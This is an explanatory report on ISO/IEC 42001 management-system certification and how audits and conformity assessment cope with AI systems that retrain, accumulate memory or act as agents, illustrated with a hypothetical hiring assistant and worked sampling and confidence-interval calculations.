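# Management-system standards for AI and the conformity assessment of adaptive systems

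## What are management-system standards and conformity assessment, and what makes a system adaptive?

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets written requirements. *Conformity assessment*, an overview by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives everyday examples, such as laboratories testing blood for signs of disease and inspectors checking fire extinguishers at regular intervals. Management-system standards set requirements for an organisation's policies, roles, processes and records, and an auditor can check whether the organisation meets them. ISO 9001, on quality, is the best-known example. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO published with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in December 2023, covers artificial intelligence.

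The EU AI Act, by contrast, is a product law. A company that wants to sell a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must first show that this particular system meets the Act's requirements.

Management-system standards and conformity assessment were both in use before they were applied to AI. ISO/IEC 17000, which defines the terms used in conformity assessment, traces them back to product certification for "traditional manufactured goods" (ISO/IEC, 2020). A kettle that passes its safety test in March will be nearly the same in September, but many AI systems will have changed by then. Most disputes over how to assess these systems start from that fact.

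### Requirements on an organisation and on a product

ISO/IEC 17000 defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The requirements apply to the "object" of the assessment, which can be almost anything, including a product, a design, a set of data, a person or a whole organisation. Anyone reading a certificate therefore has to find out what its object was.

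ISO 9001 certification assesses a firm's management system. According to *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, customers can expect a certified firm to have worked out what they and the law require of its products, to monitor the required characteristics, and to correct faults, including those found after delivery. They can't infer from the certificate that anyone has certified the product, that it is better than a competitor's, or that every unit conforms. Bureau Veritas, a certification company, warns clients with ISO 9001 or ISO 27001 certificates that the mark covers their management system, not their products, and that they may have to add a statement saying so on web pages that show a product.

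ISO/IEC 42001 also applies to the organisation. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a separate technical diagnosis to accompany the audit, notes that the standard prescribes no system architecture and assigns no security levels to components. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares the standard with the AI Act and an American framework, finds that it leaves the question of which risks are too high to context, contract or law. Two certified companies can therefore set different limits on acceptable risk.

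Under the AI Act, the object of conformity assessment is the AI system. *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard from CEN/CLC JTC 21, the European committee that writes AI standards, ties the assessment to the point when a provider places the system on the market or puts it into service. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that then uses the system under its own authority.

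The two kinds of requirement are connected. The draft is a management-system standard for providers who must comply with the Act. It defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001 also includes customers' expectations. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, also allows a product-certification scheme to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests.

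Requirements also differ in whether they prescribe an activity or a result. "Test the ranking for sex bias before every release and keep the results" is a process requirement. "The shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women must lie within three percentage points of each other" is a performance requirement. A company can meet the process requirement even if the test shows a large bias, because it only has to run the test and keep the results. It can also meet the performance requirement by luck, without any process for detecting whether the gap widens the following month.

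Management-system standards consist mostly of process requirements, but product law also contains many. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's article on data into questions for companies that build hiring tools. One question, about the data themselves, is whether the test data represent the diversity of the applicants the company expects. Another, about the company's process, is whether it regularly revisits its assumptions as jobs change. The difference matters for systems that change, because a measured result applies only to the version that was measured, while a process can carry over to the next version if people keep following it.

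### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product, or an organisation checks itself. A consultant whom the maker hires and controls counts as the first party. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object. This is usually a large customer auditing its supplier, but the definition also includes consumer groups and regulators acting for consumers. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

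The resulting statement is called a declaration when a first party issues it and a certification when a third party does; the standard has no term for a second party's statement. These labels indicate how independent the assessor is, not how thorough the assessment was. A maker with full access to its own code and data can run tests that an outside auditor with a few days on site cannot.

A third-party certificate involves a chain of organisations. ISO and IEC only write the standard; ISO neither certifies anyone nor lets anyone use its logo in connection with certification. A certification body, usually a company, audits the applicant and issues the certificate. An accreditation body may examine the certification body and formally recognise it as competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another and accept each other's work under a worldwide arrangement. Since 1 January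 2026, a single new body has run this arrangement in place of the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Accreditation is optional, and in ISO's view a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable, but its customers have no independent confirmation that it is competent.

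For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, auditors assess the organisation's management and accreditors assess the auditors, but neither assesses the AI systems themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore concludes that the certificate attests that the organisation has a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

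The vocabulary does account for time. "Surveillance" means repeating assessment activities to keep a statement of conformity valid, and the body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* describes the usual ISO/IEC 42001 cycle as a three-year certificate with annual surveillance audits. A company that retrains its system every quarter and releases each version would release 12 versions in that period.

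### A hiring assistant

As a hypothetical example, a software company sells employers a hiring assistant that reads applications and ranks the applicants for each vacancy. The company retrains the ranking component every quarter on recent data. The assistant also relies on a large language model that another company trains and runs. It can read the employer's personnel records, send email and book interviews without a person approving each step.

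Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Here, that use is ranking applicants and arranging interviews, for stated kinds of job and under stated conditions. The language model's supplier is a separate party with its own duties. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, stress that when an agent is built on someone else's general-purpose model, the law has both the model and the system to regulate.

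Nothing about the product is far-fetched. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment among nine common categories of AI agent, with CV screening, ranking, interview scheduling and rejection emails as its typical actions. By "agent" they mean a system that

- breaks a goal into smaller tasks,
- calls on outside tools,
- carries out intermediate steps without approval for each,
- alters things outside itself, such as a calendar or a database, and
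- adjusts its plan in the light of results.

### Four kinds of adaptation

"Adaptive" can mean quite different things when applied to an AI system. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 techniques for modifying a trained model. Two of its dimensions, what changes and how long the change lasts, are especially useful to an assessor. If we also include an agent's own choices, there are four kinds of adaptation to consider.

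The simplest kind of change is an update that the provider releases. Every quarter the hiring assistant's ranking component gets new weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The weights stay fixed between releases. Nobody knows at the first release what the later ones will contain, but the provider can decide in advance how it will produce them: which data it will use, which tests it will run, and what score would block a release.

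An AI system can also change when the supplier replaces its underlying language model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a study of racial bias in résumé screening, found that the direction and size of the bias depended on which model was used, when its developer had trained it and how the prompt was worded. The direction reversed between model generations. A provider that moved to a newer model without changing its own code could therefore disadvantage a different group of applicants, while its bias test results from the older model would still identify the original group.

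Another problem with retraining is that the system's outputs, such as its shortlists, may become training data for the next version, a possibility that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* raises as a question. If employers mostly interview the people the assistant ranked highly, the next quarter's evidence about who makes a good hire comes largely from the assistant's earlier choices.

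In the second kind of adaptation, the system keeps learning in use, so its weights change as it works. The provider fixes the starting weights, the learning rule and perhaps some limits on how far the weights may move, but not what the weights will be on any later date. If each employer's copy learns separately, there is soon no single system to assess. Afdideh and colleagues point out that retraining gradually becomes continual learning as the steps get smaller. This would happen to the hiring assistant if its provider went from retraining it quarterly to nightly, and then to adjusting it after every click by a recruiter. As updates became more frequent, the pause for testing a new version before it ranks real people would disappear.

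Memory and context can alter a system's behaviour without changing the model. A language model's output depends on its context, which is all the text it receives with a request, including instructions, retrieved documents and notes from earlier sessions. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes prompts as a light form of external memory, since developers typically keep the underlying model fixed and adapt the system by changing the text. If the personnel records show that the last ten promotions in sales went to graduates of two universities, the assistant may rank the next applicant differently after reading them. An inspector who compared the model's weights before and after would find no difference, because the stored text can change after release while the weights and surrounding code stay fixed.

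Engineers can limit what a system may change after release. In *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), the memory component may choose among permitted settings, update its stored state and give the model a length-limited note at the start of a task. It cannot add program code or act in the environment itself. This design fixes the form of memory at release and leaves only the content open to change, which gives an assessor something definite to examine. But the categories of adaptation also interact. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), which compares changes to context with changes to weights, suggests that further training can improve how agents use stored experience, and recommends studying the two together.

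Readers of the AI Act might suppose that memory falls outside it. The legal definition of an AI system includes those that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which could be taken to mean retraining alone. Nannini and colleagues read the phrase to cover accumulated memory and learning from context too. ("May" matters as well: CEN/CLC JTC 21 add a note that not every AI system has the ability to adapt after deployment.)

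The last kind is an agent's choice and combination of actions. Even if the weights, memory and list of tools stay the same, the assistant can do something no tester has seen it do. The provider fixes the assistant's tools and permissions, but the number, order and content of its steps are determined during use. With three tools, a run of ten steps allows 3^10 = 59,049 different sequences of tool calls, not counting the possible wordings of an email. Most of these are harmless or pointless. But reading a personnel record and emailing an applicant may each be proper, while an email telling the applicant why the previous jobholder left is a breach of confidence. Testing each tool on its own would miss this. Strictly speaking, nothing in the system has changed in such a case; its description never determined its behaviour in that much detail.

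Freezing everything would not solve the problem, because the world changes too. Engineers call the result drift, and Afdideh and colleagues distinguish two main forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the right answers holds, as when the employer opens an office abroad and starts to receive unfamiliar kinds of CV. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, as when the sales job moves online and the traits that used to mark a good salesperson no longer do. Monitoring the inputs alone can often detect covariate shift. Detecting concept drift usually requires labelled outcomes, which are costly and, in hiring, slow to arrive, since an employer may need a year to learn whether someone was a good choice. Retraining is the standard remedy for drift, so a provider that stopped retraining to keep its paperwork accurate could end up with a system that ranks people badly.

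### The file and the system

Before the first sale, the hiring assistant's provider has to assemble technical documentation, which an assessor or authority uses to judge whether the system complies. Some of the claims in it are about results already obtained, such as the scores that a particular version produced on a set of test applications. ISO/IEC 17000 calls confirming these claims verification. Other claims are about future use, above all that the assistant is fit to rank applicants for the jobs and employers the provider has in mind. Confirming such a claim is validation, which the standard defines modestly as "confirmation of plausibility for a specific intended use".

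The step from one to the other is short for the kettle but long for the hiring assistant. A year after the first sale, the provider has retrained the ranking four times, the supplier may have replaced the language model, the personnel records have grown, and the assistant has probably carried out sequences of steps that nobody tried in testing. What can a file written before release establish about such a system?

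## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require an organisation to assess and write down?

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 writes down how it will make decisions about AI, then keeps records to show that it made them that way. Much of this paperwork covers the whole organisation, but some covers a particular AI system and can go out of date when the organisation retrains the model or adds a tool.

The wording is the same in each official edition. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national version. The European standards organisation CEN approved ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) "without any modification" on 13 March 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. Standards bodies in 34 countries had until September 2026 to give it national status and withdraw conflicting standards. The standard that supports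 the AI Act's rules for providers is EN 18286, not EN ISO/IEC 42001.

Clauses 4 to 10 state the obligations, using "shall". Annex A lists controls that an organisation chooses from. Annex B gives advice on each control, mostly using "should".

### Scope, roles and policy

The company starts by working out its roles (clause 4.1). The maker of the hiring assistant provides an AI system and is also a customer of the firm that supplies the language model. These roles affect which requirements and controls apply to it, and to what extent. It must also consider the intended purpose of every AI system it develops, provides or uses.

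The organisation then decides what the management system covers and documents that scope (4.3). The scope can be limited to part of a company, so it might include the hiring assistant but exclude a payroll product from another division.

Top management must set an AI policy that commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and to improving the management system (5.2). The company must also set AI objectives under the policy, monitor them and, "if practicable", make them measurable (6.2). The three-point limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates could be one of these objectives, but the standard does not require the hiring company to choose that objective or that number.

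### Assessing and treating risk

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. Clause 6.1.2 therefore requires the organisation to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. The organisation must then consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It estimates the likelihood where it can, assigns a level to each risk, compares that level with its own criteria and decides which risks to treat first. It must design the process so that repeated assessments can give "consistent, valid and comparable results".

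Risk treatment (6.1.3) means deciding what to do about those risks:

1. The company selects treatment options and works out which controls they need. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a test, a rule or a human check.
2. It compares its controls with Annex A to make sure that it has left out nothing necessary, and adds controls of its own where the annex falls short.
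3. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including some and excluding others.
4. It draws up a treatment plan, and designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

A count of the table in Annex A gives 38 controls, grouped under ten objectives, although secondary sources disagree about the number. None is compulsory in itself. A company could exclude event logging, for example, if it found logging unnecessary in its risk assessment and explained why in its statement of applicability. It doesn't have to justify departing from the advice in Annex B, which contains most of the standard's material on updates, drift and continuous learning.

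A note to the definition of a control states that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Clause 8.3 therefore requires the organisation to verify that its risk treatment plan works, and to revise the plan if it doesn't.

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies these steps but not how to carry them out. It refers to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on managing AI risk, including how to decide how much risk to accept and how to analyse effects on the organisation, individuals and society in one process. ISO/IEC 23894 also covers in more detail the objectives and sources of risk that Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 only outlines.

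### Assessing the impact on people

Clause 6.1.4 requires a separate AI system impact assessment. The organisation must determine how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking account of the technical and social setting and the places where the system will operate. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment.

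The two assessments overlap, and sources draw the line between them differently. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, from the British trade association techUK, presents impact assessment as identifying foreseeable effects and risk assessment as setting strategies to reduce them. This separates them slightly too sharply, because the risk assessment also has to analyse consequences for individuals. It is more useful to distinguish them by starting point, with risk assessment beginning from the organisation's objectives and impact assessment from the people affected. A qualified applicant who misses an interview because of a poor ranking is harmed whether or not this threatens any of the company's objectives, and a company that began only from its objectives might overlook that harm.

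ISO/IEC 42001 devotes less than a page of its main clauses to the impact assessment. In May 2025, ISO/IEC published a separate guidance document on the subject, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005). The document has separate headings for intended uses, unintended uses, system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also covers thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, and includes a classification of harms and benefits and a sample template.

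The law firm CMS's summary, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, says organisations should reassess when there are changes in the intended use, the users, customers' expectations, the operating environment, or applicable laws and policies. CMS often writes that organisations "must" do these things, although the standard itself offers guidance. ISO (2025) recommends carrying out assessments from design through to post-market monitoring and updating them as needed.

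### What goes on file and when the work repeats

Clause 6 requires the organisation to plan its assessment processes, and clause 8 requires it to carry them out more than once during operation.

| Activity and clause | What the company must document | What triggers a repeat or update |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (4.3) and AI policy (5.2) | The scope and the policy | For the policy, planned intervals or need, if the company adopts control A.2.4 |
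| AI objectives (6.2) | The objectives | The company updates them "as appropriate" |
| AI risk assessment (6.1.2, 8.2) | The process and the results of every assessment | Planned intervals, or significant changes that "are proposed or occur" |
| Risk treatment (6.1.3, 8.3) | The process, the necessary controls, the statement of applicability and all results | New risks that need treatment, or a treatment that fails |
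| AI system impact assessment (6.1.4, 8.4) | The results of every assessment | Planned intervals, or significant changes that "are proposed to occur" |
| Monitoring and measurement (9.1) | Evidence of the results | A schedule that the company sets |
| Internal audit (9.2) | Evidence of the audit programme and its results | Planned intervals |
| Management review (9.3) | Evidence of the results | Planned intervals |
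| Corrective action (10.2) | The fault, the response and its results | Any failure to meet a requirement |

The organisation must also document the actions it takes on AI risks and opportunities and the competence of its staff. For everything else it does under the system, it must keep enough records to give confidence that it followed its plans.

The triggers for the risk assessment and the impact assessment differ by a few words. Suppose the supplier replaces the assistant's language model without warning. Clause 8.2 calls for a new risk assessment because a change has occurred. Clause 8.4, read literally, doesn't call for a new impact assessment until the next planned date, because nobody at the hiring company proposed the change. The difference may just be loose drafting. Clause 8.1 also requires the company to review the consequences of unintended changes and reduce any harm. A conscientious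 company would therefore probably look at the effects on applicants anyway, though one that wanted to do the minimum could cite the wording of clause 8.4.

The word "significant" matters more. The standard defines 26 terms of its own, and "significant change" isn't among them. The company also chooses the planned intervals. It could therefore write a procedure that treats quarterly retraining as routine and reassesses the system only once a year. (Clause 6.3, "Planning of changes", is no help here, because it concerns changes to the management system rather than to an AI system.)

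Internal audits check whether the company follows its own rules and those of the standard. The auditors may be staff or outsiders working on the company's behalf, provided they are selected to keep the audit objective and impartial. The results go to the relevant managers. Top management then reviews the whole management system, using trends in faults, monitoring results and audit findings. The review covers an individual product, such as the hiring assistant, mainly through those trends. If the company wants a certificate, a certification body carries out a separate audit.

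When the company finds a nonconformity (a requirement it has not met), it must correct the problem, deal with the consequences and look for the cause. It must also check whether the same fault exists elsewhere. Releasing a retrained ranking component without the bias test that the company's procedure requires would be a nonconformity. If a team ran the test, found a gap of five points and released the component anyway, whether that was a nonconformity would depend on the limit the company had set.

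### Controls that deal with change

Several Annex A controls give more content to the vague triggers in clause 8, at least for a company that adopts them. Control A.5.2 requires a process for assessing impacts throughout a system's life. The guidance in Annex B suggests circumstances that could call for an assessment, including significant changes in

- how critical the intended purpose and context are,
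- how complex the technology is and how much it automates, or
- how sensitive the data are.

Other controls govern the release of a new version. The company specifies requirements for any "material enhancements" to an existing system (A.6.2.2), defines how it will verify and validate the system (A.6.2.4), and makes sure the system meets appropriate requirements before deployment (A.6.2.5). Release criteria in the guidance include required tests, performance targets and managers' approval. These controls can catch a bad quarterly update even if the company never classes it as significant.

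Control A.6.2.6 covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support once the system is in use. The guidance on this control contains the standard's fullest treatment of continuous learning. If a system trains further on data from its own operation, the organisation should monitor whether it still meets its design goals. According to the guidance, performance can also change without any learning, usually because of drift, and monitoring can show when to retrain. The guidance also recommends procedures for telling users about updates, including new or modified intended uses.

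The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 states that systems which learn continuously need "special consideration" because their behaviour changes during use. However, the standard sets no limit on how far a system may move from its tested state and no minimum frequency for monitoring. It also does not explain how to apply the triggers in clause 8 to a long series of small changes. If the hiring assistant adjusted its weights after every click by a recruiter, no single adjustment would look significant, so the company would have to rely on its monitoring and the next planned assessment.

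Control A.6.2.8 requires the company to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. The logs can include the time of each use, the data processed and any outputs outside the system's intended range. The guidance sets no fixed period for keeping them. It doesn't mention recording the order of an agent's steps, which an investigator would need to find out why the assistant had sent a confidential detail to an applicant.

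Under control A.9.4, the company ensures that people use a system according to its intended uses and documentation. For the hiring assistant, this is mainly the employer's responsibility, if the employer has also adopted the standard. Logs can serve as evidence that the employer used the assistant as intended. Control A.10.3 covers suppliers, and under its guidance a company should consider how closely it needs to monitor them, including the supplier of the language model.

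The standard contains much less on autonomy. One sentence in Annex C notes that the level of automation can affect safety, fairness or security. The guidance on using AI recommends considering whether automated decisions are appropriate, and suggests human reviewers with the authority to override outputs. No provision covers a system that plans a series of actions and picks its own tools. The control on "tooling resources" (A.4.4) covers resources such as algorithms, optimisation methods and software for building models, not an agent's access to a calendar or an email account. A company can still apply the general clauses to agents, but it has to work out for itself what to assess.

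### The hiring assistant's records

Suppose the company writes its first risk entry, intended-use statement and impact assessment in March. In June it retrains the ranking component on recent data, and in September it gives the assistant a web search tool that looks up applicants online. The entries below are invented, and the last two columns show how each change on its own would affect these records.

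| Record | Entry in March | After retraining | After adding web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Equally qualified women make the shortlist less often than men | Probably still applies | Still applies, but the register lacks new risks, such as confusing two people with the same name |
| Evidence | A gap of 1.8 percentage points in a test on 4,000 qualified applicants | Stale, because it describes the old weights | Stale, because the ranking can now draw on other information |
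| Limit | A gap of 3 points | Holds | Holds |
| Treatment | A bias test before each release and a recruiter's review of each shortlist | Holds if staff follow it | Incomplete, because the test data contain no web pages |
| Remaining risk | The head of product accepts it | Stale, because the acceptance relied on the old result | Stale |
| Intended use | Rank applicants for office and sales jobs from their CVs and application forms, and arrange interviews once a recruiter approves the shortlist | Holds | Wrong, because the assistant no longer works from CVs and forms alone |
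| People affected | Applicants, and employees whose records the assistant reads | Holds | Incomplete, because search results also concern friends, relatives and namesakes |
| Harms | Missed interviews and leaks from personnel records | Same kinds of harm, but perhaps for different people | Incomplete, because a search may reveal a pregnancy or a religion |
| Foreseeable misuse | An employer rejects everyone below tenth place unread | Holds | Incomplete, because an employer might investigate its own staff |

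Retraining mostly invalidates measurements, which the company can replace by running the same tests again, and it could largely automate this. Adding web search makes the descriptions wrong, and to correct them someone has to reconsider who could be harmed and how, which can't be done by rerunning tests.

This division can fail if a change of model reverses the direction of the bias, as in the résumé-screening study. The first row would then name the wrong group, and a test only for disadvantage to women would miss the problem. The company would do better to word the entry as a difference in either direction.

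The standard also treats the two changes differently. Adding web search would count as a material enhancement on most readings. It involves more sensitive data, and the altered intended use would be a reason to reassess under ISO/IEC 42005, so skipping the assessment would be hard to defend. Retraining on the same kind of data for the same purpose does not clearly meet any of these descriptions. The company then has to rely on its release tests and monitoring, which both depend on controls it chose to adopt.

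Even a fresh number can be weak evidence. Suppose that the March test included 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and that the assistant shortlisted 20% of the men and 18.2% of the women. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 2,000 + 0.182 × 0.818 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0124,

or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly −0.6 to 4.2 points, so the test can't rule out a gap above the company's limit of 3. To bring the top of the interval down to 3 with the same rates, the company would need about 8,200 applicants of each sex.

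ISO/IEC 42001 sets no sample size. The requirement for "valid" results gives auditors some grounds to object, but only if they ask how large the test was and can judge whether that was enough. The company would also need enough suitable test cases every quarter, drawn from current applicants if the applicant pool had changed.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The company in the example chose the limit of three points itself. Clause 6.1.1 requires it to have criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but doesn't require those criteria to be strict. A competitor could choose ten points, follow every step properly and also conform. On this view, conformity shows only that a company follows rules it set for itself.

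The standard's defenders can reply that it has to fit very different organisations. ISO describes it as applicable across industries and to organisations of all sizes, including public agencies. A limit on differences in shortlisting rates would be irrelevant to a factory that uses computer vision to find cracks in welds. The approach is also not unique to ISO. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a comparison of its own AI risk framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which matches clause 6.1.1 of the draft to an item in the framework on determining and documenting "organizational risk tolerances".

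The standard and the law also restrict the company's choices. Its policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, and anti-discrimination law applies whatever limit the company picks. The company must also identify what interested parties require, although it decides which of those requirements the management system will address.

The need for a general standard is a convincing reason not to set universal numerical limits, but it doesn't justify letting a company keep its own limits private. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a company to publish its risk criteria, and the company decides which outsiders, if any, see the results of an impact assessment. An employer choosing between two conforming suppliers might never learn that one tolerates a gap three times as large as the other. A duty to disclose the criteria would suit a weld inspector as well as a hiring company.

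Systems that change pose a further difficulty, because no clause requires the company to fix its limit before it sees the result. If the June version shows a gap of 4.2 points, which is over the limit, the company could retrain again, or it could raise the limit to 5 and have a manager approve the new figure. The guidance on verification lists "performance requirements" among the things to reconsider when a system misses its targets. Raising the limit is sometimes reasonable, since the first one may have been a guess. Version control should leave a trace of the change, and an auditor could ask how the June assessment remains comparable with the one in March.

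## How is an AI management system audited, and what does a certificate prove?

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, which reads the company's documents, interviews its staff and checks a sample of its records. If the company passes, the certification body issues a three-year certificate and returns every year to check again. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs this work for all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses certification bodies with a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which reproduces most of both standards clause by clause.

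### Application and scope

Suppose the maker of the hiring assistant applies for certification. It states what it wants the certificate to cover, which processes it outsources, and whether consultants helped build its management system. The certification body checks that it is competent to carry out the certification, and must give reasons if it declines the application.

The company proposes the scope, but the certification body must make sure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also make sure that the statement of applicability (the company's list of controls, with reasons) reflects those processes and risks. The company's risk assessment must cover its links to services outside the scope. So the company could leave out its payroll product, but it would struggle to leave out its dependence on the language model. The auditors would examine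 how the company manages the model's supplier, but not how the supplier trains the model.

Before the audit, the company has to report any relevant information that it can't show the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body concludes that it can't do an adequate audit without that information, the audit can't take place until the company grants access. An audit can therefore go ahead without the auditors seeing the code if the certification body thinks the remaining evidence is enough.

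### The auditors and their time

The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bases audit time on the number of people under the organisation's control who take part in AI life cycle processes, and then applies adjustment factors. NSAI, Ireland's standards and certification body, makes these adjustments for features of the organisation and its AI systems.

*Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, gives the base figures for audit time. The hiring company needs 13 auditor days if it has 50 people working on AI and counts as having several roles, because it both supplies an AI system and uses someone else's model. It would need 6.5 days with ten people or fewer, and 17.5 days with 126 to 175. This time must cover both the visit and writing the report.

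The base figure doesn't depend on how many versions the company releases. A team of ten starts from 6.5 days whether it retrains its system every night or once a year, and any difference has to come from the adjustments.

Each auditor needs a university-level education or its equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know all the controls in Annex A and understand machine learning, bias and impact assessment. If there are signs of serious harm to people, the team must also be able to trace them to the part of the management system that failed.

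A team leader normally needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after 2025, the year of publication, audits under the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 can count instead. This concession is understandable in a new field, but some early team leaders may know far more about access controls than about biased rankings. One year of AI-related work is also little preparation for judging whether a test on 4,000 applicants can support a three-point limit. The team can bring in a technical expert, who advises under an auditor's direction.

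The certification body must also stay independent. It may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out their internal audits. Its auditors can point out opportunities for improvement but can't recommend specific solutions.

### From document review to site visit

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, to understand how the company has designed its management system and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. They report in writing anything likely to count as a nonconformity in stage 2, and the company gets time to deal with it. If the problems are serious, the certification body can postpone or cancel stage 2.

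In stage 2, the auditors aim to confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures", as ISO/IEC 42006 puts it. For the hiring assistant, they might read the procedure that requires a bias test before each release, ask for the June release, find the test result and the manager's approval, and interview the engineer who ran the test. ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists interviews, observation and review of records as methods. It allows others, but it doesn't require auditors to run the assistant on their own test applications.

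Besides reviewing paperwork, the Stage 2 auditors have to determine whether the company has achieved its AI objectives. If the three-point limit on the gap in shortlisting rates is one of them, the auditors need evidence that the assistant meets it, which will usually be the company's own test results. A company that has set no such objective doesn't have to show this as part of the check on its objectives.

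### What a sample can miss

Auditors can't read everything, so ISO/IEC 17021-1 has them gather evidence by "appropriate sampling". It doesn't say how many records they should read.

Suppose the hiring company has 200 change records, one for each alteration to its software, data or models over the year. Ten of them are defective, because someone skipped the bias test or approved the change after release. An auditor picks ten records at random. If N is the number of records, D the number of defective ones and n the number the auditor reads, the chance of seeing no defect is

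P(no defect) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Here that gives

C(190, 10) / C(200, 10) = 190/200 × 189/199 × … × 181/191 ≈ 0.59.

So the auditor has about a 59% chance of finding nothing wrong, although one change in 20 broke the company's own rules. To cut that chance below 5%, the auditor would have to read 51 of the 200 records, about a quarter. A random sample of ten would miss a single disastrous change 95% of the time.

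Repeated audits are more likely to find defects. If the defect rate stayed the same and auditors drew ten records from a new set of 200 at the first audit and at each of two annual follow-ups, the chance that all three samples looked clean would be 0.59³, or about 21%. But by the second follow-up, the defects would have had two more years to do harm.

A good auditor selects records by risk rather than at random, and ISO/IEC 42006 calls for a "risk-based selection of audit evidence". Suppose five of the ten defective records concern the 20 most urgent releases, when staff were in a hurry. An auditor who reads ten of those 20 records has less than a 2% chance of seeing no defect. This is a strong argument for using experienced auditors, who know where people skip steps. Selective sampling is less likely than random sampling to find a defect if the company picks the records or the auditor guesses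 wrong about where the defects are.

An auditor who samples change records will not find a change that nobody recorded. If the supplier replaced the language model without telling the company, there may be no record of the change. The auditor could catch this by starting from the supplier's release notes or the assistant's logs and checking whether the changes they show appear in the company's records.

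The audit team must tell the company at the closing meeting that its evidence came from a sample and is therefore uncertain, and the audit report carries a similar disclaimer. The certificate doesn't have to include this warning, so an employer who sees only the certificate may never learn of this uncertainty.

### Nonconformities and the decision

Auditors record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence for it. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it doesn't. One release in ten without a bias test would probably be a minor nonconformity, but four in ten would give the auditors reason to doubt that the control works. Several minor nonconformities under the same requirement can also amount to a major one.

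For a minor nonconformity, the company needs a plan that the certification body accepts. For a major one, the company has to correct the problem, and the certification body must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. If the certification body can't verify the correction within six months of the last day of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. The company must work out the cause of a nonconformity itself, since auditors aren't allowed to suggest causes.

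The people who decide on the certificate can't be the people who did the audit. This guards against an auditor who has grown friendly with the client, though the decision-makers still depend largely on what the auditor chose to look at and write down.

### Surveillance and renewal

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and there must be at least one in every calendar year except a year of recertification. These audits needn't cover the whole management system, but they always include internal audits, management review, complaints, earlier nonconformities and "review of any changes". If the auditors' conclusion is positive, the certification body can keep the certificate in force without a separate decision.

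In the third year, before the certificate expires, auditors carry out a recertification audit, reviewing the whole management system again along with the surveillance reports. If recertification isn't complete by the expiry date, the certificate lapses. The certification body can restore it within six months once the outstanding work is complete, but after that the company needs at least a new stage 2 audit.

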